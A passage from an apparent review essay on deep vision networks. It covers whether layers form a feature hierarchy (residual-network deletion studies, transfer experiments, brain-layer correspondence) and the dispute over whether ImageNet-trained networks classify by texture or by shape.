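Some features recur in several layers. Curve detectors of some kind appear in four successive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a, and mixed4a also has larger high-low frequency detectors. The curve units lose their echoes by mixed3b, so the later layers improve an existing feature as well as adding new ones. Unit 406 in mixed4a, an apparent curve detector that responds to the rims of cups, lies somewhere between a shape detector and an object detector. Many of the curve units in that layer are in the branch with 5×5 filters, which seems to specialize in 3D geometry.

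The survey gives no numerical measure of complexity, and its conclusions depend on how the researchers named the units. For example, "cat" is the concept in a labelled dataset that best matches unit 372 of mixed3b, which would make the unit an object detector in the fifth layer, but the researchers concluded that it detects whiskers pointing left. Other mixed3b units seem to be partway towards detecting an animal's body parts, but they respond to so many other things that the researchers could not describe them simply.

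### Deleting layers from residual networks

If every layer builds a new level of features from the level before, removing a layer should ruin everything after it. Researchers have tested this in residual networks, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015. These networks consist of blocks, and each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input:

y(i) = y(i − 1) + f(i)(y(i − 1))

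Here y(i) is the output of block i, and f(i) is usually two or three convolutional layers. A skip connection carries the input past those layers.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie contrasted residual networks with the classical visual hierarchy, in which each stage depends only on the one before. They trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, then deleted one block at a time without retraining. Most deletions made no noticeable difference, but deleting a block that reduces resolution had a modest effect. In VGG, a network without skip connections, deleting any one of the 15 layers reduced accuracy to chance.

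Deleting ten blocks at random raised the residual network's error from about 6 per cent to about 20 per cent, and deleting twenty severely damaged its performance. The error also rose gradually when Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs of blocks, even though this put later operations before earlier ones. Deleting blocks from a 200-layer network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

Veit and colleagues explained this by counting the routes through the network. With two blocks, information can skip both, pass through either one or pass through both, which makes four paths. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths. If d blocks are deleted, the fraction of paths of length x that survive is

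C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With 54 blocks and ten deletions, about 34 per cent of the paths through five blocks survive, compared with 1.5 per cent of those through 17 blocks and 0.035 per cent of those through 27, the most common length. Deletion therefore mostly removes long paths.

The long paths also contribute little to training. Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. They trained another network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so it never used the longest paths. Its error was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for a network trained in the usual way, and the difference was not statistically significant.

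Each block applies a ReLU to the sum of many paths, and the response to a sum generally differs from the sum of the responses, so the paths are not really separate networks. But other experiments also suggest that the 110-layer network does not need 110 successive steps. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block and as many weights as the 110-layer network. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42 per cent, compared with 6.61 per cent for the original 110-layer design and 6.37 per cent for an improved version. *On residual network depth* (2025) still treats the value of extreme depth as unsettled and cites evidence that wide, shallow residual networks can outperform thin, very deep ones.

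These results are evidence against a new level of features at every layer, but they are compatible with a shorter hierarchy. A path through 5 to 17 blocks of this network passes through 10 to 34 layers, more than AlexNet's eight. InceptionV1 has no skip connections, so its layers may depend on one another more, as they do in VGG. VGG's collapse does not prove that it has a hierarchy, however, since a layer may fail simply because its input arrives in an unfamiliar form.

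### Layers that refine a feature

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, wrote that the practice of treating each layer as a new level of representation "probably dates back to" Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper. They kept the levels but assigned them to stages instead of layers. A stage is a series of blocks with the same resolution and the same number of channels. In their account, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of each feature, and the other blocks improve it. The estimates should be right on average after every block:

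E[a(k) − A] = 0

Here a(k) is the estimate after block k, A is the value that the stage is approaching, and E is the average over images.

Greff and colleagues checked this in a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The last stage, which has only three blocks, tended to underestimate the features. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it may appear, because nobody can observe A directly. A test needs a substitute, such as the stage's final output, and a series of random additions would also get closer to its own end point.

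An example that Greff and colleagues took from another study is easier to interpret. In the first block of one stage, the nine image patches that most strongly activated one channel showed three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed highlights. The channel still detected highlights but had become better at telling them from light sources, apparently by using more of the surroundings.

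Refinement also explains why deleting or swapping blocks does so little harm, since each block still receives roughly the kind of input it was trained on. But Veit and colleagues could swap blocks only within a stage, because blocks in different stages have different numbers of channels. Their experiment therefore did not test whether the order of the stages matters, and a hierarchy of a few stages remains possible.

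Vision transformers separate feature complexity from receptive-field size, because even a unit near the input can depend on every patch of the image. In 2021 Maithra Raghu and colleagues reported that representations were more alike across depth in vision transformers than in residual networks, and that skip connections contributed strongly to this. Similar activity in two layers does not prove that they contain the same features, but it gives little support to the idea that features change sharply at every layer. The 2026 work on cross-layer transcoders also gives little support to this idea for image patches.

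### Whether later features become more specialized

The hierarchical picture suggests that early features should be useful for almost any visual task, while late ones should suit the objects the network learned to recognize. To measure this, Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500 and trained an eight-layer network on each, network A on one and network B on the other. They copied the first n layers of network A, froze them and trained new later layers on network B's classes. In a control experiment, the frozen layers came from network B itself.

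The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly when the third layer was also transferred, and more with layers 4 to 7. The control networks also lost accuracy when Yosinski and colleagues froze the middle layers, especially layers 4 and 5, though the task had not changed. Neighbouring layers in the original network had adjusted to each other during training, and retraining only the upper layers could not restore that match. The control had nearly returned to full accuracy by layers 6 and 7, so most of the transfer loss at those layers came from specialization.

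When Yosinski and colleagues transferred layers between random sets of classes, accuracy fell 8 percentage points by the last transferred layer. But both sets contained cats and dogs, so a feature could be specific to cats and still transfer. When they transferred layers between 551 man-made and 449 natural classes, accuracy fell 25 points.

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues repeated the man-made and natural experiment in 2025 with newer networks. They first used ConvNeXt and transferred only its depthwise filters. A network with all its depthwise filters frozen reached 86.9 per cent on natural classes, the same as a network trained normally. Shuffling the filters among layers reduced accuracy only to 86.2 per cent. Repeating the filters of the first three layers throughout the network did not change accuracy.

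In a further experiment, filters from a network trained on photographs of food scored 9.5 points higher at recognizing cat and dog breeds than filters from a network trained on the breeds themselves. The food dataset has about 75,000 training images and the pet dataset about 4,000. Across six datasets, larger datasets generally supplied better filters, even when their subjects were unrelated to the new task.

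Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, then asked how few shapes could replace the trained filters. They approximated every filter f by a scaled and shifted copy of some shape g from a small set:

f ≈ a · g + b

They began with 50 shapes and removed them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until about eight remained. In the largest ConvNeXt V2, replacing 49,632 filters with eight shapes lowered ImageNet accuracy from 86.3 to 82.8 per cent without retraining. Using eight random shapes instead gave an accuracy of 0.09 per cent.

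These experiments show that the spatial filters do not specialize with depth, but a unit's feature also depends on which channels it combines. Features could therefore still grow more complex with depth, even if the filters in the deepest layers are general-purpose. In ConvNeXt, any specialization would have to come from the pointwise layers, which mix the channels. When Babaiee and colleagues transferred only these layers, accuracy fell on every dataset, even when the source and target were the same. This could be because the pointwise layers are specialized, or because the transfer disrupted layers that had adjusted to each other.

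Babaiee and colleagues' test of ResNet-50, a residual network with ordinary convolutional layers, is a stronger challenge to Yosinski and colleagues because it transferred the channel mixing too. With all 49 convolutional layers frozen, the network kept 92.5 per cent of its original accuracy on natural classes. Networks with 101 and 152 layers also kept most of theirs, while those with 18 and 34 layers lost much more. Babaiee and colleagues argued that if specialization naturally increased with depth, the deeper networks should have lost more. But the three deeper networks also pass 2,048 channels to the final classifier, compared with 512 in the two shallower ones. A wider layer may retain more information useful for a new task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

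Transfer is also an indirect measure of complexity. An eye detector is complicated but useful for recognizing many animals, so good transfer from late layers does not show that their features are simple.

### Matching layers to cortical areas

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks built for object recognition with recordings from macaques. In such studies, researchers predict a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the responses of a layer's units, fitting the weights on some images and testing them on others. The best network's last layer predicted neurons in IT best, and an intermediate layer predicted neurons in V4 better than the last layer did. In 2015 Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven extended the approach to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of people, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of brain called voxels. Early layers best predicted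 voxels in early visual areas, and later layers those in later areas.

A network can predict two visual areas well even if its layers don't follow the order of those areas. For instance, the most V4-like unit that Pospisil and colleagues found in AlexNet was in the seventh of its eight layers. Brain-Score, a widely used measure, averages how well a network predicts V4, IT and behaviour. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence between the Human Brain and Artificial Neural Networks* notes that this average may not adequately capture how information flows across layers and areas.

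In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) measured how closely the order of layers in 29 networks trained on ImageNet matches the order of visual regions in the brain. They used fMRI recordings of three people who viewed 1,250 photographs. For each of up to 1,000 units per layer, they found which of five regions best predicted the unit's response: V1, V2, V3, V4 or a group of higher object-responsive areas. They numbered the regions from 1 to 5 and calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values, between a unit's layer and the number of its best region.

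If five units in successive layers matched regions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the score would be 1. If they matched regions 1, 3, 1, 3 and 5, it would be about 0.74. Nonaka and colleagues also ran the comparison in the other direction, by finding the best layer for each voxel, and averaged the two scores.

| Network | Brain hierarchy score |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.42 |
| InceptionV1 | 0.27 |
| NASNet-Large | 0.17 |
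| ResNet-152-v2 | 0.14 |

Predicting one person's voxels from another's gave a score of 0.59, which Nonaka and colleagues treated as the upper limit. In AlexNet, the best-matching brain region moved gradually from early to late areas with depth. In InceptionV1, most layers had units that matched early, middle and late regions, and only the final classification layer clearly matched the higher areas best. Nonaka and colleagues suggested that InceptionV1 shows this pattern because each layer combines filters of different sizes, which would fit the mixture of colour units and head detectors in mixed3b. In residual networks, the best-matching region moved back and forth between V1 and V3, perhaps because skip connections carry early features into late layers.

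Across the 29 networks, those more accurate on ImageNet tended to score lower (r = −0.73), meaning they were less like the cortex in this respect. The correlation does not show that accuracy causes the mismatch, because the more accurate networks also tended to have branches and skip connections, and many belonged to the same few families. Nonaka and colleagues altered some networks experimentally and concluded that a single sequence of layers and broad spatial integration were critical for a brain-like order. Most untrained networks scored lower than trained ones, so the order comes partly from training.

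In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) objected that a layer can correlate with a brain area without performing the same function. They proposed replacing the layer's activity with brain activity. If the two correspond, the rest of the network should still identify what the person or animal saw.

Sexton and Love learned a linear translation from brain activity to each of several layers of VGG-16. They then fed translated activity for new images into those layers and measured how well the network recognized the objects. In two human fMRI datasets, activity from every area, even V1, produced the best recognition when it entered a late layer. In a third dataset, of electrical recordings from macaques, V4 and IT also both matched late layers best. When Sexton and Love analysed the macaque data by ordinary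 correlation, they found the usual pattern, with the earlier area, V4, matching earlier layers.

The two results are compatible if most activity in an early area reflects simple properties of the image while a small part carries information about the object. Correlation is sensitive to the larger part, while Sexton and Love's test is sensitive to the part that helps classification. Sexton and Love reported that standard classifiers applied directly to the fMRI data performed at chance. This suggests that the network contributed something, and that late layers do not do better simply because they are closer to the output, with the translation acting as a new classifier. They also found that VGG-16 tends to remove noise as it processes an image, so errors introduced at an early layer need not grow. Still, an early layer may require finer detail than fMRI can supply, so failure there does not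 prove that V1 lacks early features.

### Doubts about the order of cortical areas

Information about objects could reach early areas through feedback. Sexton and Love tested this by dividing the macaque recordings into 10-millisecond intervals and applying Granger causality, a test of whether past values of one signal improve predictions of another. For overall firing, V4 predicted IT first, as a feedforward hierarchy requires. For the activity that allowed the network to recognize the image, IT predicted V4 first. Later, each area predicted the other in both measures. A source shared by both areas can also produce such predictions, so the analysis supports feedback from IT but does not prove it.

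Feedback would blur any match between layers and areas, because an area's activity would represent different levels at different times, and fMRI is too slow to separate them. Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio, whom Greff and colleagues cite, offer another way to compare the two systems. They found that the blocks within a stage can sometimes share weights with little loss of performance. Such a stage is equivalent to one set of connections used repeatedly, so it might correspond to a single cortical area processing an image over time, or to several areas exchanging signals.

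In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen arranged the macaque's visual areas into levels, using the cortical layers in which connections start and end. In 2007 Felleman and Jay Hegdé argued that this anatomical hierarchy is not a reliable guide to processing. Direct comparisons of neurons in different areas had not shown the steady increase in complexity that many researchers assumed, and some routes did not follow the order, such as the fibres that run from V1 to V4 without passing through V2. Even a single area can contain several levels, as the wide range of tolerance among mouse V1 neurons shows.

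Hegdé and Felleman's argument implies that a network whose layers fail to match V1, V2, V4 and IT in sequence might be departing more from an idealized diagram than from the cortex. V1 and IT still differ, since IT neurons generally have much larger receptive fields and respond more selectively to objects. Experimenters could test how much of the object information in V4 depends on feedback by silencing IT while an animal views photographs and checking whether V4 activity becomes worse at driving the late layers of VGG-16.

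## Whether networks classify by texture or by shape

A network that builds curves out of edges, and wheels out of curves, does not necessarily recognize a car by its shape, because it can compute a feature and still give that feature little weight when choosing a label. Since 2018 researchers have tested whether networks rely on texture or shape by altering photographs and recording which labels people and networks give them. Their results conflict, partly because they distinguish texture from shape in different ways.

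### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) called this expectation the shape hypothesis and quoted the *Nature* review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton as an example. They contrasted it with a texture hypothesis, that the surface patterns of objects matter more to a network than their overall shapes. Ordinary photographs cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses, because a photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur. They therefore made "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

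They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until a trained network's responses to it meet two conditions. The responses at each position must resemble those to the cat, and their table of channel products must match the one for the elephant skin. The diversity term in feature visualization uses the same table. Each entry is a sum over all positions, so the table captures the skin's pattern without its layout.

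The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. The textures came from 48 images, mostly of animal skin or fur, or of many copies of one object, such as a crowd of bottles. All four networks in the study had classified every source image correctly. The 16 categories included cat, elephant, car, clock, knife and oven. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. Their analysis excluded the 80 images whose shape and texture belonged to the same category.

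Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues translated the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

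Suppose a network labels 100 of these images, giving 12 the category of the shape, 48 the category of the texture and 40 some other category. Its shape bias is 12 / (12 + 48), or 20 per cent, and the 40 other answers have no effect on it.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

InceptionV1, the network with the well-studied curve detectors, chose the texture about twice as often as the shape. (The copy in this experiment came from a public model library, and its weights may differ from those in the Circuits articles.) People hardly ever chose the texture. When Geirhos and colleagues asked another group to ignore the shapes and report the textures, those participants still showed a substantial shape bias.

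Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the bias was built into the networks by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a guide to the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 per cent. The same design can therefore learn to classify mainly by shape, so the preference for texture must come largely from ordinary training.

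Geirhos and colleagues also argued that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust. The network trained only on repainted images was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 under most of the distortions in their main test. On a standard set of 15 corruptions, however, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on both the repainted and the original images lowered the score to 69.3. The benefit may therefore come more from the variety of the training images than from shape bias itself.

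### Classifying from small patches

A network might prefer texture simply because ImageNet rarely requires anything else. In 2019 Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far a network could get without combining the parts of an image. They modified ResNet-50 so that its last convolutional units could see only a small square patch, and called the result a BagNet. It computes a list of 2,048 features f(p) for each patch p, multiplies them by weights w(c) for each class c, and averages over the P patches:

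score(c) = (1/P) Σ w(c) · f(p)

A BagNet averages the evidence from patches of an image, so the arrangement of the patches does not affect the result. A picture of five separate wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a complete bicycle, because the picture contains more wheels.

With patches 17 pixels wide, the BagNet's top five predictions included the correct class for 80.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches the figure was 87.6 per cent, compared with about 93 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50, which uses the whole image. The curves that activate InceptionV1's curve detectors have a radius of about 60 pixels, so a 33-pixel patch can contain only about 30 to 45 degrees of such a curve. A network can evidently classify most ImageNet photographs using patches too small to contain a longer arc.

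Because each patch contributes separately, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches had determined a classification. Beaks identified flamingos, and the place where a suit meets a neck identified grooms. The strongest evidence for the tench, a large fish, was often fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. A beak is a small shape rather than a texture in the everyday sense, so BagNets show only that a network can do without the overall arrangement of an object, not that it can do without shape.

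They also don't show that ordinary networks work the same way, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similarities. They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method that keeps local features but moves them around. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognize. They also masked several separate patches of a photograph. If a network merely adds up evidence, masking all the patches together should have the same effect as the sum of masking each one alone. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks the parts interacted more, so the patch-counting description fits VGG-16 better than ResNet-50 or its successors.

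### Why training favoured texture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked what in training produces the bias. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ambiguous images labeled by either shape or texture. In one set, each image was a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so shape and texture differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it faster and from fewer examples. Convolutional networks therefore have no general difficulty learning shape.

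One cause of texture bias is random cropping, a routine step in preparing training images. Programmers usually cut a random piece from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of it, and enlarge it to full size before showing it to the network. A small crop often cuts off the object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on the centre of each photograph instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent and that of AlexNet from 28.2 to 37.5 per cent.

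They then made the surfaces less reliable by distorting colours, blurring and adding noise to half of the training images. The effects added up, and each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape chosen | Texture chosen | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
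| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes to more of the images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network chose the shape more often than the texture, although it was not trained on any paintings, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 5.5 points lower than with standard training. That drop helps explain why engineers who tuned networks for ImageNet accuracy ended up with texture-biased ones. The network's design mattered less. A network that used attention instead of convolution, as vision transformers do, scored 20.2 per cent, close to the 23.2 per cent of a matched convolutional network.

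### Objections to the test

By the early 2020s, many researchers treated texture bias as an established property of convolutional networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argued that the cue-conflict test does not support this conclusion. In their view, the test measures which of two conflicting cues determines the network's answer, and a cue can do so because it is conspicuous rather than because the network depends on it in ordinary photographs. The test also offers only two options, shape and texture, and leaves out colour.

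They also criticized the images. Style transfer carries over colours and small contours along with the texture, so the "texture" of a chair may include recognizable pieces of chair. It also spreads the texture over the background, while the shape occupies only part of the picture, which favours texture in any network that adds up evidence across positions. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut the textures to fit inside the objects' silhouettes and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced, which gives this objection some support.

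Burgert and colleagues suspected that the human scores were too high because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. This is plausible, but measuring the effect would require repeating the experiment with written labels. The icons are unlikely to account for most of the gap between 96 and 31 per cent.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, supported these complaints with measurements. They asked people to identify the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images and calculated how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, so people could not clearly identify many of the textures. Networks that did well on the shape cue also tended to do well on drawings of edges, but not on silhouettes.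 Even the shape half of the test therefore seems to measure local contours more than an object's overall form.

The shape-bias score can be misleading because it is a ratio. Kim and colleagues pointed out that a network which gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same shape bias as one which gets 80 and 20 per cent. In Hermann and colleagues' data, a ResNet-50 trained to judge the orientation of photographs had a shape bias of 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for one trained on labels. Yet it chose the correct shape for 14.2 per cent of the images, hardly more than the other network's 13.5 per cent. Its score was higher mainly because it recognized far fewer textures.

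Limiting the network to a short list of categories also changes the result. With this limit, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested chose the shape for 20 per cent of the conflict images and the texture for 30 per cent, on average. When all 1,000 ImageNet classes were allowed, the same networks chose the shape for 4 per cent of the same images and the texture for 21 per cent. The formula gives a shape bias of 40 per cent for the first pair of averages and 16 per cent for the second.

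### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed to measure reliance instead of preference. They weakened one cue in a photograph, left the others as intact as they could, and recorded how much accuracy remained:

relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on original images

Burgert and colleagues disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them. A three-by-three grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the overall shape of the object but keeps many of its parts. A six-by-six grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts as well, and they called this the suppression of local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but is designed to preserve strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

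Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The people chose from an alphabetical list of written labels and could also answer "not clear". The table gives relative accuracy for the people and six of the networks.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
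| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept nearly 80 per cent of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, but lost almost three quarters of it when the small squares were shuffled. A network that depended mainly on texture should have been hurt most by the filter. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that reliance on local shape may have been counted as texture bias in the cue-conflict test. Modern training considerably reduced ResNet-50's reliance on local shape, but EfficientNet, which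 also had an advanced training recipe, remained as dependent on it as the basic network. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, came closest to the human results.

The basic network depended more on local shape than on texture in 88 per cent of ImageNet classes. It depended unusually little on local shape for classes such as zebras, corn, spiders' webs and guacamole.

The features that networks relied on varied with the subject matter of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on five datasets from each of three fields, using a version of relative accuracy that sets chance performance to zero. On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most. On medical images, such as photographs of skin and microscope slides of tissue, removing colour often reduced accuracy substantially, as one would expect where the diagnosis depends on a stain or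 discolouration. Classifying aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture, since fields and residential areas have a characteristic surface but no fixed outline. A network first trained on ImageNet relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture and colour when it was then trained on aerial images. These results are evidence against any fixed preference in convolutional networks, and they agree with Hermann and colleagues' findings on training data.

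Burgert and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. No filter removes texture completely or leaves everything else untouched. Shuffling creates false edges where the squares meet. Some of the modern networks had trained on images with pieces cut out or pasted in, which may have prepared them for shuffled squares. The human participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and had few categories to choose from.

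The false edges created by shuffling are a larger problem than Burgert and colleagues suggested. They drew these edges as lines on the intact photograph and tested the networks again. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7 per cent with real shuffling. The lines alone account for 46 of the 93 percentage points lost. Not all of this loss is an artefact, since the lines also interrupt genuine contours, but the raw figures probably overstate the reliance on local shape.

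Shuffling small squares also doesn't rule out the patch-counting strategy of a BagNet. If a BagNet's patches are 33 pixels wide and the squares 37, only about 2 per cent of patches lie wholly inside one square. The rest cross a border and combine different parts of the photograph. A model that completely ignores the arrangement of an object would therefore also do badly on this test. On this evidence, the basic ResNet-50 needs intact pieces of the image a few dozen pixels wide.

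### A reply and the dispute over definitions

A comparison between texture and shape is fair only if the two alterations are equally severe. By the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their method, a bilateral filter left about 52 per cent of an image's texture, while shuffling on a six-by-six grid left about 18 per cent of its shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling is the more severe alteration.

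Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, made this argument in a direct reply. They noted that such measures have no common scale, and that moving a picture five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape scores although the object is as recognizable as before. They proposed to measure how much an alteration reduces the differences between categories. For this they described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and found the combinations of features that best separate the 16 categories in the original photographs. The separability J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, and the damage done by an alteration is

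SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If blurring lowers J from 2.0 to 1.2, the index is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them smoothly to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. They then compared the effects where the two alterations had similar index values. All five convolutional networks were less accurate on blurred images than on warped ones. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these two alterations.

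Their objection is sound, but their result reverses the earlier one less clearly than it seems to, because they changed the image alterations as well as the scale. Smooth warping bends an object's outline but leaves its small parts largely recognizable, so it hardly tests the local shape that Burgert and colleagues meant. Blurring removes small contours together with texture. The index also depends on the hand-designed features, which may miss information that a network uses. Jiang and colleagues fitted up to 512 components to only 800 images, so the separation in the original photographs may partly reflect those particular images.

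Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of texture. Geirhos and colleagues defined a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they allowed it to contain small shapes, as a crowd of bottles does. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive pattern and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of a part as local shape. A tuft of fur or the edge of a feather could be classed as either texture or local shape. Both accounts, like the BagNet results, indicate that much of the information an ordinary ImageNet network uses lies within small regions, and that the network relies less on an object's overall outline than people do.

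Kim and colleagues tried to avoid the difficulty by testing each cue separately, on classes where people judged it to be decisive. They chose ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral, and collected 300 images of each. They score a network by the position of the correct class in its ranking of all 1,000, averaged over N images:

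mean reciprocal rank = (1/N) Σ 1/rank

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet ranked the correct class first for 46 per cent of the shape images and 63 per cent of the texture images, so they can use shape without texture. The two figures don't show which cue the networks prefer, though, because they come from different classes that may differ in difficulty.

Researchers still report the older score. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) applies it to networks whose training imitates how human vision develops, and usually gives the median over categories rather than one figure for all images. A median can hide a few categories in which a network still classifies by texture almost every time, so scores from different publications are not always comparable.

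### How curve detectors fit in

InceptionV1 can have curve detectors and still have a low shape bias, because its score for each class is a weighted sum of features, and the label depends on the weights as much as on the features. For example, an image of a cat with elephant skin might activate a cat-shape feature and an elephant-skin feature, both at strength 1. If the shape feature adds 2 to the score for "cat" and the skin feature adds 5 to the score for "elephant", the network will give "elephant" a probability of about 95 per cent when these are the only options, even though the shape feature is fully active. In a line drawing of the same cat, which has no skin texture, the shape feature would determine the label.

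Hermann and colleagues found that the final stages of two networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-50, discard some of the shape information that the convolutional layers compute. They froze the networks and trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or the texture of conflict images from the activity of particular layers. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a classifier could identify the shape for 77.9 per cent of the images and the texture for 65.6 per cent, where chance would give 6.25 per cent. AlexNet's own label matched the shape for only 19.3 per cent. In ResNet-50, the corresponding layer yielded 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture. In both networks, the accuracy for shape fell in the layers that follow.

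A separate classifier can use information that the network doesn't, and it may recognize shapes from a few local contours. The result therefore proves that the network contains information about shape, but not that it has detectors for whole objects. One could delete all ten curve units and repeat the cue-conflict test to see how many shape decisions disappear.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a research community divided between those who take meaningful features almost for granted and sceptics who think that networks respond mainly to texture, local structure or imperceptible patterns. They wrote that many of the sceptical papers were more careful than the press reports about them, and that the belief that networks understand nothing beyond texture had become quite common. They also thought that people lacked the words to distinguish a detector for an object from a detector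 for a texture that usually accompanies it. For example, the unit in mixed4a that responds to fur looks at first like a detector for dogs' heads.

Olah and colleagues based their answer on thousands of hours spent examining individual neurons, most of which they found understandable. The curve units respond to plain drawn lines that have no surface pattern, which is strong evidence against the claim that networks contain only texture detectors. But this evidence does not rebut Geirhos and colleagues, who measured decisions. Olah and colleagues studied what the units detect and how the weights connect them, and neither shows how much a curve contributes to the label "cat". Later features in InceptionV1 can therefore combine earlier ones even if many of the network's decisions do not rest on the assembled shape.

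### Texture in the visual cortex

A texture-based network may be more like the brain than people's answers in the cue-conflict test suggest. Those answers come at the end of a long process, and earlier stages of human and monkey vision also represent texture.

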